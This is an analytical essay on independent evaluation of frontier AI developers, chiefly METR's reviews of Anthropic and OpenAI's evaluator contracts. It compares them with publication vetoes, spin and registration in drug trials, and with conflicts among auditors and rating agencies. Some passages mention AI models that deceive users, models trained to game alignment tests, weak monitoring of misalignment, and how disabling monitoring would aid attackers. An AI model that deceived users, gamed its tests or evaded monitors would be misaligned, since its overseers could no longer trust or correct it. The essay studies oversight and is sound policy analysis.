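Researchers call it spin when a paper makes a result look better than the data justify, which can happen even when every number in the paper is correct. Suppose a blood-pressure pill fails on its primary endpoint. The paper might open with a secondary endpoint on which the pill did well, or with a group of patients who happened to benefit. It might also report that patients on the pill improved, without adding that patients on the placebo improved just as much.

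In *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (2010), Boutron, Dutton and colleagues examined 72 papers on trials that had missed their main endpoint. They found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts, the short summaries that many doctors read instead of the paper. Boutron's team later gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials, some with the original spin and some rewritten without it. Those who read the spun versions rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale.

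METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, described in the previous section, similarly found that the conclusion of the developer's own safety case was stronger than the evidence behind it. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic planned changes to its report in response to METR's review, so METR wrote a second review that accounted for them. It published both and advised readers to use the first, which described the report as METR had originally received it. If METR had published only the second, readers would have seen a better-argued report and a milder review, without knowing how weak the original report was.

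### Who may publish a trial

Sponsors of drug trials often have a contractual say over publication. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche and colleagues, 2006) examined 44 protocols that Danish ethics committees had approved in the mid-1990s. Forty restricted the researchers' right to publish. In 22, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting papers mentioned these restrictions.

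*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda and colleagues, 2016) found much the same in a larger sample. Of 647 protocols for trials that involved industry, about 70% mentioned an agreement on publication. In 86% of those agreements, the company could review the manuscript or block it. Journal articles seldom disclosed the agreements, and some of the disclosures contradicted the protocol.

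The 86% figure includes both mild and severe terms. A company that may take a month to check a paper for patentable material has much less power than one that can forbid publication. Neither study shows how often companies used their powers. But a veto can matter even if nobody uses it, because a researcher who needs the sponsor's approval has a reason to write a paper the sponsor will approve.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

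The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require written approval and so resemble the stricter half of the Danish protocols. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those grounds or set a deadline for an answer.

These terms restrict fewer results once OpenAI releases a model. The clause covers any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date, and it treats each version and snapshot separately. An assessor's results on the version that customers use should stop being confidential on this ground once that version is out. But OpenAI doesn't release the version without safeguards, or most of the early checkpoints, so results from those stay confidential. The public would learn the most from those results about what a model could do for a determined criminal. Under another excerpt,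 the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but most models are obsolete by then.

OpenAI described the same division in its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey. Evaluators who independently test a released model may publish without OpenAI's approval, but they need approval to publish tests done before release. OpenAI also has the final say over what goes into its system cards. It shows evaluators its summaries of their work before publishing them, so they can at least object if a summary is misleading.

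The survey also let developers commit in advance to reprinting an evaluator's report without redactions, an option OpenAI did not choose. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose it, along with several weaker options, but declined to name its evaluators, so outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it kept the commitment.

In practice OpenAI has let outside firms publish more than its contracts require. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that it reviewed and allowed them to publish. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version left out: some details of the assurances that OpenAI had given METR, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions.

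That is reassuring about GPT-5, but a list of approved reports doesn't show how many reports OpenAI refused to approve, or how many an evaluator decided not to write because approval seemed unlikely. Medical journals have the same weakness, since they don't show how many studies went unpublished.

### Newer terms for evaluators on site

Transluce got better terms for its assessment inside OpenAI, including editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can appeal against a redaction just as it can against a refusal of access, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text in any case. Transluce may also say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has a similar right to say when redactions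 affect its conclusions.

The main exception is that Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which OpenAI uses but has not released. Transluce will have access to at least one. Suppose it finds that this model deceives users three times as often as any released model. Transluce could tell the board's committee, but its public report would cover only the released models and might look reassuring. It could perhaps hint at the problem by saying that restrictions had affected its conclusions.

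OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep unannounced models secret. But Apollo sees some of the worst risks in internal use, and under this agreement outsiders will have to trust the committee to act on what Transluce finds there.

### A veto that Anthropic did not use

METR's work with Anthropic in autumn 2026 produced reports under two sets of terms. The first report, published on 20 October, examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. In August Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", a change that drew most of the press coverage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

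Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably "low", mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

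METR's review told the public that Anthropic's safety case was poor. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR made small changes to the wording and improved some of its methods, but it kept all of its conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic was not using its veto to suppress criticism, at least in this case.

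The public still didn't see all the evidence behind the review. METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that the company had left out of the public version. Those examples, which readers couldn't see, led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could leave the review untouched because it had already removed the sensitive material from its own report, so "no redactions" meant only that METR's text was complete.

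The review was also fairly light. METR based it entirely on the internal risk report and did it before the two organisations agreed on employee-like access. METR said it expected different terms in future.

### Most of the best evidence redacted

METR got much more access for its second assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could publish much less of what it saw. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself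 and was not given the chance.

This time Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR said in the report's opening lines that it had been free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

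Readers saw METR's conclusion but only the weaker part of the evidence for it. METR thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence was an estimate of 1.9 times from Anthropic's benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

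A sceptic could question the factor of 1.9, because it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the gap. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case the 1.9 was inflated. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading. Internal records might show which explanation is right, but a sceptic can't see them.

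Mowshowitz thinks the public figures are only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, and that METR was hinting at a stronger one. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. This is a serious loss because the index describes the past year, while governments most need to know whether the acceleration will continue.

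Still, Anthropic does not seem to have been hiding bad news. It let METR publish an alarming conclusion and said it broadly agreed. On the same day and under the same terms, METR published a companion review of the company's risk report, in which it disclosed that Anthropic had been less confident in private than in public. This was embarrassing for the company.

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although the terms allowed it to block the whole thing. In November it had a narrower right but removed most of the best evidence. The difference is probably due more to what METR had seen than to the contracts. In October METR had a single document that Anthropic had written for the review, while in November it had training metrics and forecasts that would be useful to a competitor. If this pattern is general, evaluators who get closer to the important evidence will be able to publish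 a smaller share of it.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some material secret. A full transcript from a biology test could serve as instructions for a criminal. An exact account of how to disable a company's monitoring would help an attacker, though the company can usually fix the fault and then allow publication. Anthropic also says it can't publish commercially sensitive information, such as details of its computing and training. Its solution is to let evaluators see this material and report their reasoned conclusions to everyone else.

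Redactions that protect trade secrets are harder to judge than those that prevent misuse. Anthropic's chief executive has called on AI companies to slow down, so the company can argue that helping its competitors go faster would be dangerous as well as bad for its business. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding almost anything useful about how Anthropic trains its models. Outsiders can't tell how much of a given redaction protects the public rather than Anthropic's lead.

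An evaluator that has seen the hidden material can judge whether the company was right to hide it. In a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) compared drafts with and without the redactions and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 in more detail, scoring them individually against four criteria. These reviews are more helpful than a company's own assurance because METR has no trade secrets of its own at stake, though it does need Anthropic's goodwill for its next assessment.

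Developers also publish some damaging facts voluntarily. In the same August report that raised its misalignment rating, Anthropic revealed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the report, although most coverage led with something else.

### Is it enough to say that something is missing?

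A right to disclose redactions is useful because it lets testing firms show readers which conclusions they are taking on trust, and it makes heavy redaction embarrassing for the developer. It can also help readers interpret a report that gives no warning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted, which gives readers some reason to think the other conclusions don't depend on redacted material.

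The antidepressant trials show why such a notice is no substitute for publishing the results. If every journal had warned that 23 of the 74 trials were missing, a doctor could have estimated that the success rate was between 65% (48 of 74), if all the missing trials had failed, and 96% (71 of 74), if they had all succeeded. The FDA's figure was 51%, below that range, because eleven of the trials published as successes had not succeeded. The doctor would have needed the trial results to discover that.

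An AI evaluator's notice is also less precise than a count of missing trials. METR has to decide whether a finding depended "significantly" on redacted material, and Transluce has to decide whether a restriction "meaningfully" affected its conclusions, so two honest evaluators could answer differently. A notice covers only a report that exists, so the public can't learn from it about an assessment that a developer vetoed.

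Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly against relying on evaluators' private judgement. She argues that the study of how humans might lose control of AI is so young that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the tests. Talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers' claims seems premature to her because the companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify.

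The comparison with company accounts supports her. An investor can accept a short opinion from an auditor because accounting rules are detailed enough that another competent auditor would probably reach the same result from the same books. In its November assessment, by contrast, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure what to make of it. More people need to read evidence of that kind, including some who disagree with METR, and a notice that it was redacted doesn't let them.

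### What the drug regulator sees

The FDA avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on publication. A company applying for approval must give the agency its protocols and data, often including individual patient records, and the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. The company can still keep its manufacturing methods secret from competitors. In medicine, whether the public may see the evidence is therefore a separate question from whether anyone with authority may see it, while AI developers tend to treat the two as one.

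Giving a regulator full access to results isn't a complete remedy. The FDA had the failed antidepressant trials for years while doctors prescribed the drugs based on journal articles. Turner could correct the record only because he could obtain the agency's reviews of the drugs it had approved. The FDA's access did much more to protect its approval decisions than doctors' prescribing decisions.

METR had no comparable standing at Anthropic. It saw only what the company agreed to show it, and it couldn't pass the evidence on to a public body. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report and asked for the full version. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refusing to provide either the full version or the omitted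 information. White called the material highly commercially sensitive, repeated that it could speed up other developers, and conceded that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Byrne (2026) answered the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but said it could still show the material to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

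Byrne has the stronger argument. If the danger is that competitors will learn how Anthropic trains its models, the company needs to keep the report from competitors, and a committee can read it without publishing it. Anthropic could fairly worry about leaks, since each extra reader adds some risk, but it had already accepted that risk with METR. Mowshowitz, who was willing to accept the redactions in order to get any report at all, wants the US Congress to go further and subpoena the company. Such a demand could also apply to evaluators. One excerpt from OpenAI's contracts allows disclosures that a law or court requires, as long as OpenAI can take part in the proceedings and the other party tries to keep the information confidential.

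## Is an evaluator free of the conflict if it takes no fee?

METR doesn't charge a fee, so it had no payment to lose when it criticised Anthropic's risk reports. Refusing fees removes the most obvious way for a developer to reward a friendly evaluator. But METR still needs access that only developers can give, and its staff belong to the same small professional world as the people they assess.

In autumn 2026 two critics argued that ties like these undermine the best-known evaluators' claim to independence. Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss to be a meaningful check on the company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked at the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. He found that many of them had the same billionaires and charities behind them, and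 staff who had moved between those charities, the AI companies and the evaluators.

### Free computing and the next invitation

Gyges objects that METR's free tokens are as good as money, since tokens are the main product AI companies sell. Gyges thinks METR would make many millions of dollars if it could resell them, though Gyges is sure it would never do so. METR doesn't say what the tokens are worth. Suppose an evaluator spends $15 million a year from donors and uses another $5 million of free computing. If developers withdrew the computing, the evaluator would have to raise a third more from donors or drop some of its research.

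METR has received tokens and access from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so no single company could cut off its whole supply if METR offended it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the free tokens in its autumn assessment of Anthropic's research mostly to analyse data. That makes those tokens more like materials for the job than a gift.

Access is much harder to replace than money, because no other company can show METR Anthropic's internal records. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, argues that METR has dealt with its dependence on developers' money but not with its dependence on their permission. METR acknowledged something similar in November, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Without changing any numbers, an evaluator with that worry might pick a less awkward question, accept a redaction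 it would otherwise have fought, or move a criticism further down the report, and each decision would probably seem reasonable at the time.

A developer can also withdraw cooperation partway through. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion. The company may have had a good reason, but outsiders would have liked to know the result, since Amodei had said in September that Anthropic meant to redouble its safety work.

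Vehicle emissions tests show that the fear of losing customers can make a tester lenient, even when the fee is small and doesn't depend on the result. In New York State, drivers choose a private garage to test their car, and the state limits what the garage may charge. Garages that can't compete on price can still compete by being lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

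Like the garages in the emissions study, METR stands to lose the next job rather than the payment for this one. Two differences give METR less reason to be lenient. A driver who fails can try another garage, but a developer that drops METR will struggle to find a replacement with the same standing. Journalists, competitors and members of parliament also read METR's reports, while nobody outside notices one lenient emissions test. A third difference gives METR more reason to be lenient, because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, whereas a garage has hundreds of customers and can risk annoying one of them. The emissions study is therefore good evidence that repeat business can make inspectors lenient, but a poor guide to how lenient it makes an AI evaluator.

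### Job offers and former employers

An assessor on METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined its offer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed this and said a colleague without the conflict had reviewed the assessor's work.

Leading AI companies pay much more than non-profits usually can, so an assessor who hopes for an offer has a reason to impress the company's staff, or at least not to annoy them. This assessor declined the offer, which is evidence that the money did not win them over, but nobody could have known that during the job talks. A colleague who reviews the draft can spot a weak argument, but may not notice if bias kept the assessor from asking a question in an interview.

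Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that METR still answered "No" to a question about simultaneous employment in the checklist for AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testing. The answer was accurate because the question covers only people who work for the developer during the evaluation. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report, on the page Bak-Coleman cites.

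He also gives examples of evaluators who had worked with the developer they evaluated. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people, and who is listed as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the checklist in that report doesn't mention the earlier job. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that people also leave Anthropic for METR.

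A former job at the developer could sway an evaluator either way. Some people stay loyal to old colleagues, and others leave because they think the company is dangerous and would be glad to prove it. A former employee also knows where to look for problems. Readers can weigh this only if they know about the job, so leaving it off the checklist is a fault even if it didn't affect the findings.

### Shares in the company under test, or in its competitor

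Former employees may also own shares. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over AI safety, left two months before his shares would have vested, or become his to keep. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". An evaluator who left with $2 million in vested shares would lose $20,000 by publishing a critical report that lowered the company's value by 1%.

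Tech Policy Press lists shareholdings as a threat to an assessor's independence, along with bonuses tied to an AI company's financial performance. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluating it. It accepts only payment for its work from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and refuses their grants and investments. METR's published summary of its policy commits it only to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest. Apollo, which charges fees, therefore has a stricter public rule on shareholdings than METR, which does not charge them.

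An evaluator can also have a developer as a shareholder. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in a $50 million funding round in April 2025. OpenAI is therefore letting a company partly financed by a competitor work on its training runs. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He leaves open whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

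If Anthropic does still own part of Goodfire, the worry is that Goodfire would be too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient, because Anthropic might benefit from bad news about OpenAI. But Goodfire also wants OpenAI as a customer, and reportedly turned down an offer to become part of OpenAI. Nobody can assume that these opposing interests cancel out. OpenAI presumably knew about the investment and judged the risk acceptable. That protects OpenAI's secrets better than it protects readers, who need to know about the investment when they weigh what Goodfire publishes.

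### Donors with a stake

METR is funded by donations, so critics have traced where its donors got their money. One critic, Gyges, starts with Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the main funder of non-profit work on AI. Its primary backers are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR seems to have mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

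Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but concedes that there is no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, an investor's shares would influence a METR report only if the investor cared more about the share price than about the purpose of the gift, the charity passed on that preference, and METR gave in to it. A donor who pays for AI testing out of fear of AI might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one.

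The more plausible danger is that evaluators will be generally reluctant to upset the small set of funders that *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified. An evaluator that depends on three donors will know what they think without being told.

METR's rule against accepting gifts from employees of the leading AI companies prevents them from funding it directly, and the rule may soon matter much more than it has so far. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which it estimated at up to $37.8 billion. The pledge names no recipients. If some of the money goes to independent charities that choose their own grantees, METR will have to decide whether accepting a grant from one of them breaks its rule. Smaller evaluators without such a rule could already be hoping for a share.

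People also move between the funders and the companies. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes one such move in November 2025, by a long-serving staff member who left to help design the character of Anthropic's models. The author showed the post to both organisations' communications teams before publishing it, but said the views were personal.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the charity linking them to the evaluators were called "Carboniferous Giving". Most people would probably trust those evaluators less, and METR's own policy judges conflicts by that loss of trust. Under the policy, staff should imagine publishing all the details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". By that standard, critics don't have to show that a tie changed a finding. But they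 do need the details of the tie, and Bak-Coleman's map of connections uses much the same kind of line for a distant grant as for a recent job. He used AI extensively to draw the map and invites readers to report errors.

### Friends, spouses and desk neighbours

Gyges worries most about personal ties. METR has written that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as having a conflict of interest.

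The clearest public example is METR's investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, though a reader might still want to know when OpenAI first approached him. Nothing in Curi's account suggests that the marriage affected the findings.

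Embedding evaluators inside a company will create more ties of this sort. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go for Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Embedded evaluators therefore become friendly with staff through the same conversations that keep them well informed.

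Some evidence comes from clothing and electronics brands, which rely on private auditors to check their suppliers for unsafe or illegal working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when an individual auditor had inspected that factory before, whoever was paying. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, and a factory may improve between visits, so leniency may not fully explain either pattern. Still, the second pattern suggests that if the same few people evaluate the same developer year after year, they could become lenient even if they take no fee.

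Factory audits are more like embedded assessments than emissions tests are, because the inspector spends time on site and relies on managers for information. But a factory audit normally goes to the brand that buys from the factory, and a brand that depends on the audit has its own reason to want it to be accurate. METR's embedded reports are for the public, which didn't hire METR and can't replace it.

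The same study found that less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations too. A rule barring everyone with a friend or former employer in the industry might therefore make AI testing more independent but worse at finding faults.

### Attacks from the other side

Gyges and Bak-Coleman fear that evaluators are too soft on AI companies. Curi reports that some of METR's political critics have singled out its staff for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on AI risk. In this view, an evaluator might also exaggerate the risks because its friends and funders already believe in them. Some White House officials and AI executives also see the existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies.

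An evaluator could be biased in both directions at once, for example by overstating the danger of AI in general while going easy on the company it regards as the responsible one. That combination would suit Anthropic, which sells AI while warning about its dangers. The hypothesis is reasonable, but METR's reviews don't fit it very well. METR rates the risk from Anthropic's current models as "low", which isn't alarmist, and it harshly criticizes the company's arguments.

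The proposed replacements have ties of their own. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients, as one of many businesses in the field. Such a company may have no friends at Anthropic and no interest in effective altruism, but it can have other services to sell, as Accenture, Anthropic's other main partner, does. Selling those services to a developer can sway an evaluator more than the evaluation fee does, because a critical $1 million report may endanger $50 million of unrelated business. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, which would make the reviewers the developer's rivals instead of its friends.

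### How good are the replies?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. Chiodo's account of auditing supports them. He argues that an audit team needs an expert for each role in the development team, because it can't audit a role that nobody on it understands. Few people have trained a frontier model without working for a company that makes them. This is a good reason to hire former employees, but a weaker one for letting somebody assess a company while discussing a job there. METR had other staff, including one who was free enough of conflicts to check the work.

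Gyges criticizes METR for being small, putting its staff at about 35 when Anthropic has thousands. A small staff limits what METR can examine. It is not itself a conflict of interest, but it leaves fewer people to take over when an employee has one.

Evaluators also say they have a reputation to protect, and reputation ought to matter more in AI than in emissions testing because outsiders can read the reports. Bond ratings are the best test of this argument. A rating agency publishes its opinions under its own name, and investors have little use for an agency they don't trust. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's kept charging investors until 1974, so for about four years the two rated the same bonds while paid by different parties.

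*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Standard & Poor's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While Standard & Poor's charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the conflict was greater, either because the agency could expect a higher fee or because the bond was of lower quality. A change in the economy should have moved both agencies' ratings, so it doesn't explain why the gap closed. The study shows that a public reputation didn't stop ratings from moving in the customer's favour, but it can't show that the earlier, stricter ratings were more accurate.

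Of the three markets, bond rating looks most like paid AI testing, because both have a few well-known inspectors who put their names to their opinions. The pressure could be stronger in AI, where there are far fewer developers than there are bond issuers. Reputation may also be a weaker check in AI, because investors can count bond defaults, but nobody has a similar record for predictions about AI catastrophes. However, the study is about fees, so it supports METR's decision to refuse them as much as it weakens the case for trusting reputation.

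METR's disclosures are its best defence. The public knows about the job talks, the free tokens, the shared office and the friendships because METR disclosed them, and its critics rely heavily on what it wrote. An evaluator that disclosed less would look cleaner, so it would be perverse to treat METR as the worst offender. METR (2025) also reports that its staff contributed to AEF-1, the standard it now uses to report on its own independence. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would at least involve a reviewer that had no part in writing the standard.

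Evaluators can also cite findings that must have been unwelcome to developers. In two reviews, for example, METR criticised Anthropic's statements about automated research. Cotra made stronger criticisms under her own name while working at METR. These cases show that an unpaid evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access, at least for a while.

METR's unwelcome findings don't show that it is free of bias. Suppose a fully independent evaluator would publish ten serious criticisms and a slightly deferential one would publish eight. Readers of the deferential evaluator's report would see eight criticisms and no sign that two were missing. Many industry-funded drug trials also went against their sponsors, but industry-funded trials as a group still favoured sponsors more than other trials did.

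It can also be hard to tell which findings are unwelcome. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presented METR's estimate that the pace had doubled as awkward for a company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the industry to slow down. But according to Brinsa, Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern, so the estimate also supported his argument. Jurkovic and colleagues' harsh verdict on Anthropic's misalignment report is better evidence of independence, because it is hard to see what the company gained from it.

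## Do preregistration and public registries reduce bias?

If an evaluator quietly drops an awkward question, readers of its report can't tell, because they never saw the original questions. Medical researchers address this problem with preregistration, which means recording a dated plan before anyone knows the results. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government database and the largest registry of its kind, held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. But "preregistration" refers to several different tools, and some prevent much more bias than others.

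### What a plan on record can prevent

A registry entry is a short public notice that a study has begun. On ClinicalTrials.gov, researchers state the study's purpose and design, who may take part, and its primary and secondary endpoints. Anyone can then see if a trial's results never appear, or check whether the paper features a different endpoint, as the COMPare team did. But the entry leaves many choices about the analysis open. Researchers who register "improvement in depression after eight weeks" can still choose between two rating scales, three ways of handling data from patients who dropped out, and two rules for excluding people who missed doses. Twelve different analyses would therefore fit the entry.

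An analysis plan fixes the calculations in advance to prevent p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A plan can't stop a company from leaving a finished trial unpublished, and if the plan stays private, outsiders can't check whether the researchers followed it.

With a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the introduction and methods before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The journal can no longer reject the paper for having dull results, and the researchers gain little by making the results look more interesting than they are. Reviewers can also ask for a fairer comparator while there is still time to use one. However, a sponsor that expects bad news can avoid the format.

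A registry entry or an analysis plan doesn't make a trial fair, because neither requires anyone to approve the design. A company can register a trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's, then run it exactly as planned.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary endpoint, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance but none of the earlier ones.

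The best evidence that registration caused the fall is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measurement other than the primary endpoint. If they had been free to choose their headline result after seeing the data, they could have claimed success in almost half of the trials, which is close to the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that improvements in ordinary care for heart patients contributed to the fall, since better care makes it harder for any new treatment to add a benefit. A move away from placebo comparisons doesn't explain the fall, because about 60% of the trials used a placebo in both periods. Unpublished trials don't explain it either, because the institute's large trials nearly always reach a journal.

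Their tables list every trial's primary endpoint, and a change in these endpoints probably explains some of the fall in successes. About half of the early trials (16 of 30) used a surrogate such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones, and lowering blood pressure is easier than preventing deaths. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, successes still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

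The figures for total deaths suggest that registration was not the only cause. Of the 24 early trials that reported total deaths, five found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later trials, though the difference isn't statistically significant. Researchers have little room to be selective about how many patients died, so if registration had worked only by stopping them from picking their endpoint, there would be no reason to expect fewer later trials to find a reduction.

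Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin accept that their design doesn't allow causal conclusions. The study also covers only trials that a public institute paid for, though companies often contributed drugs or money. It is therefore better evidence that researchers in general choose flattering endpoints than that registration restrains sponsors.

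### Did the sponsor's advantage shrink?

Oostrom tested this directly using the psychiatric drug trials she studied, in which the maker's involvement raised a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to then and about 0.07 in later ones, a statistically significant drop.

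Oostrom also compared registered and unregistered trials. The sponsorship effect was 0.19 in the unregistered trials and about zero in the registered ones. But only 12% of the trials were registered, so the margin of error is wide enough that registration might have made no difference or removed the whole effect.

Registered trials were also about ten years more recent, on average, than unregistered ones. In 2007 the United States passed a law requiring sponsors to post results, and the sponsorship effect kept falling afterwards. Oostrom concludes that the effect of registration is difficult to separate from these other changes.

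It is also unclear how registration alone would have produced the fall, because she attributes the sponsorship effect mainly to unpublished trials, and registering a trial doesn't publish it. Registration may have helped indirectly, because a company that knows outsiders can count its missing trials has more reason to publish them. But the timing fits a combination of registration, laws requiring results to be reported, and changing habits at least as well as registration alone.

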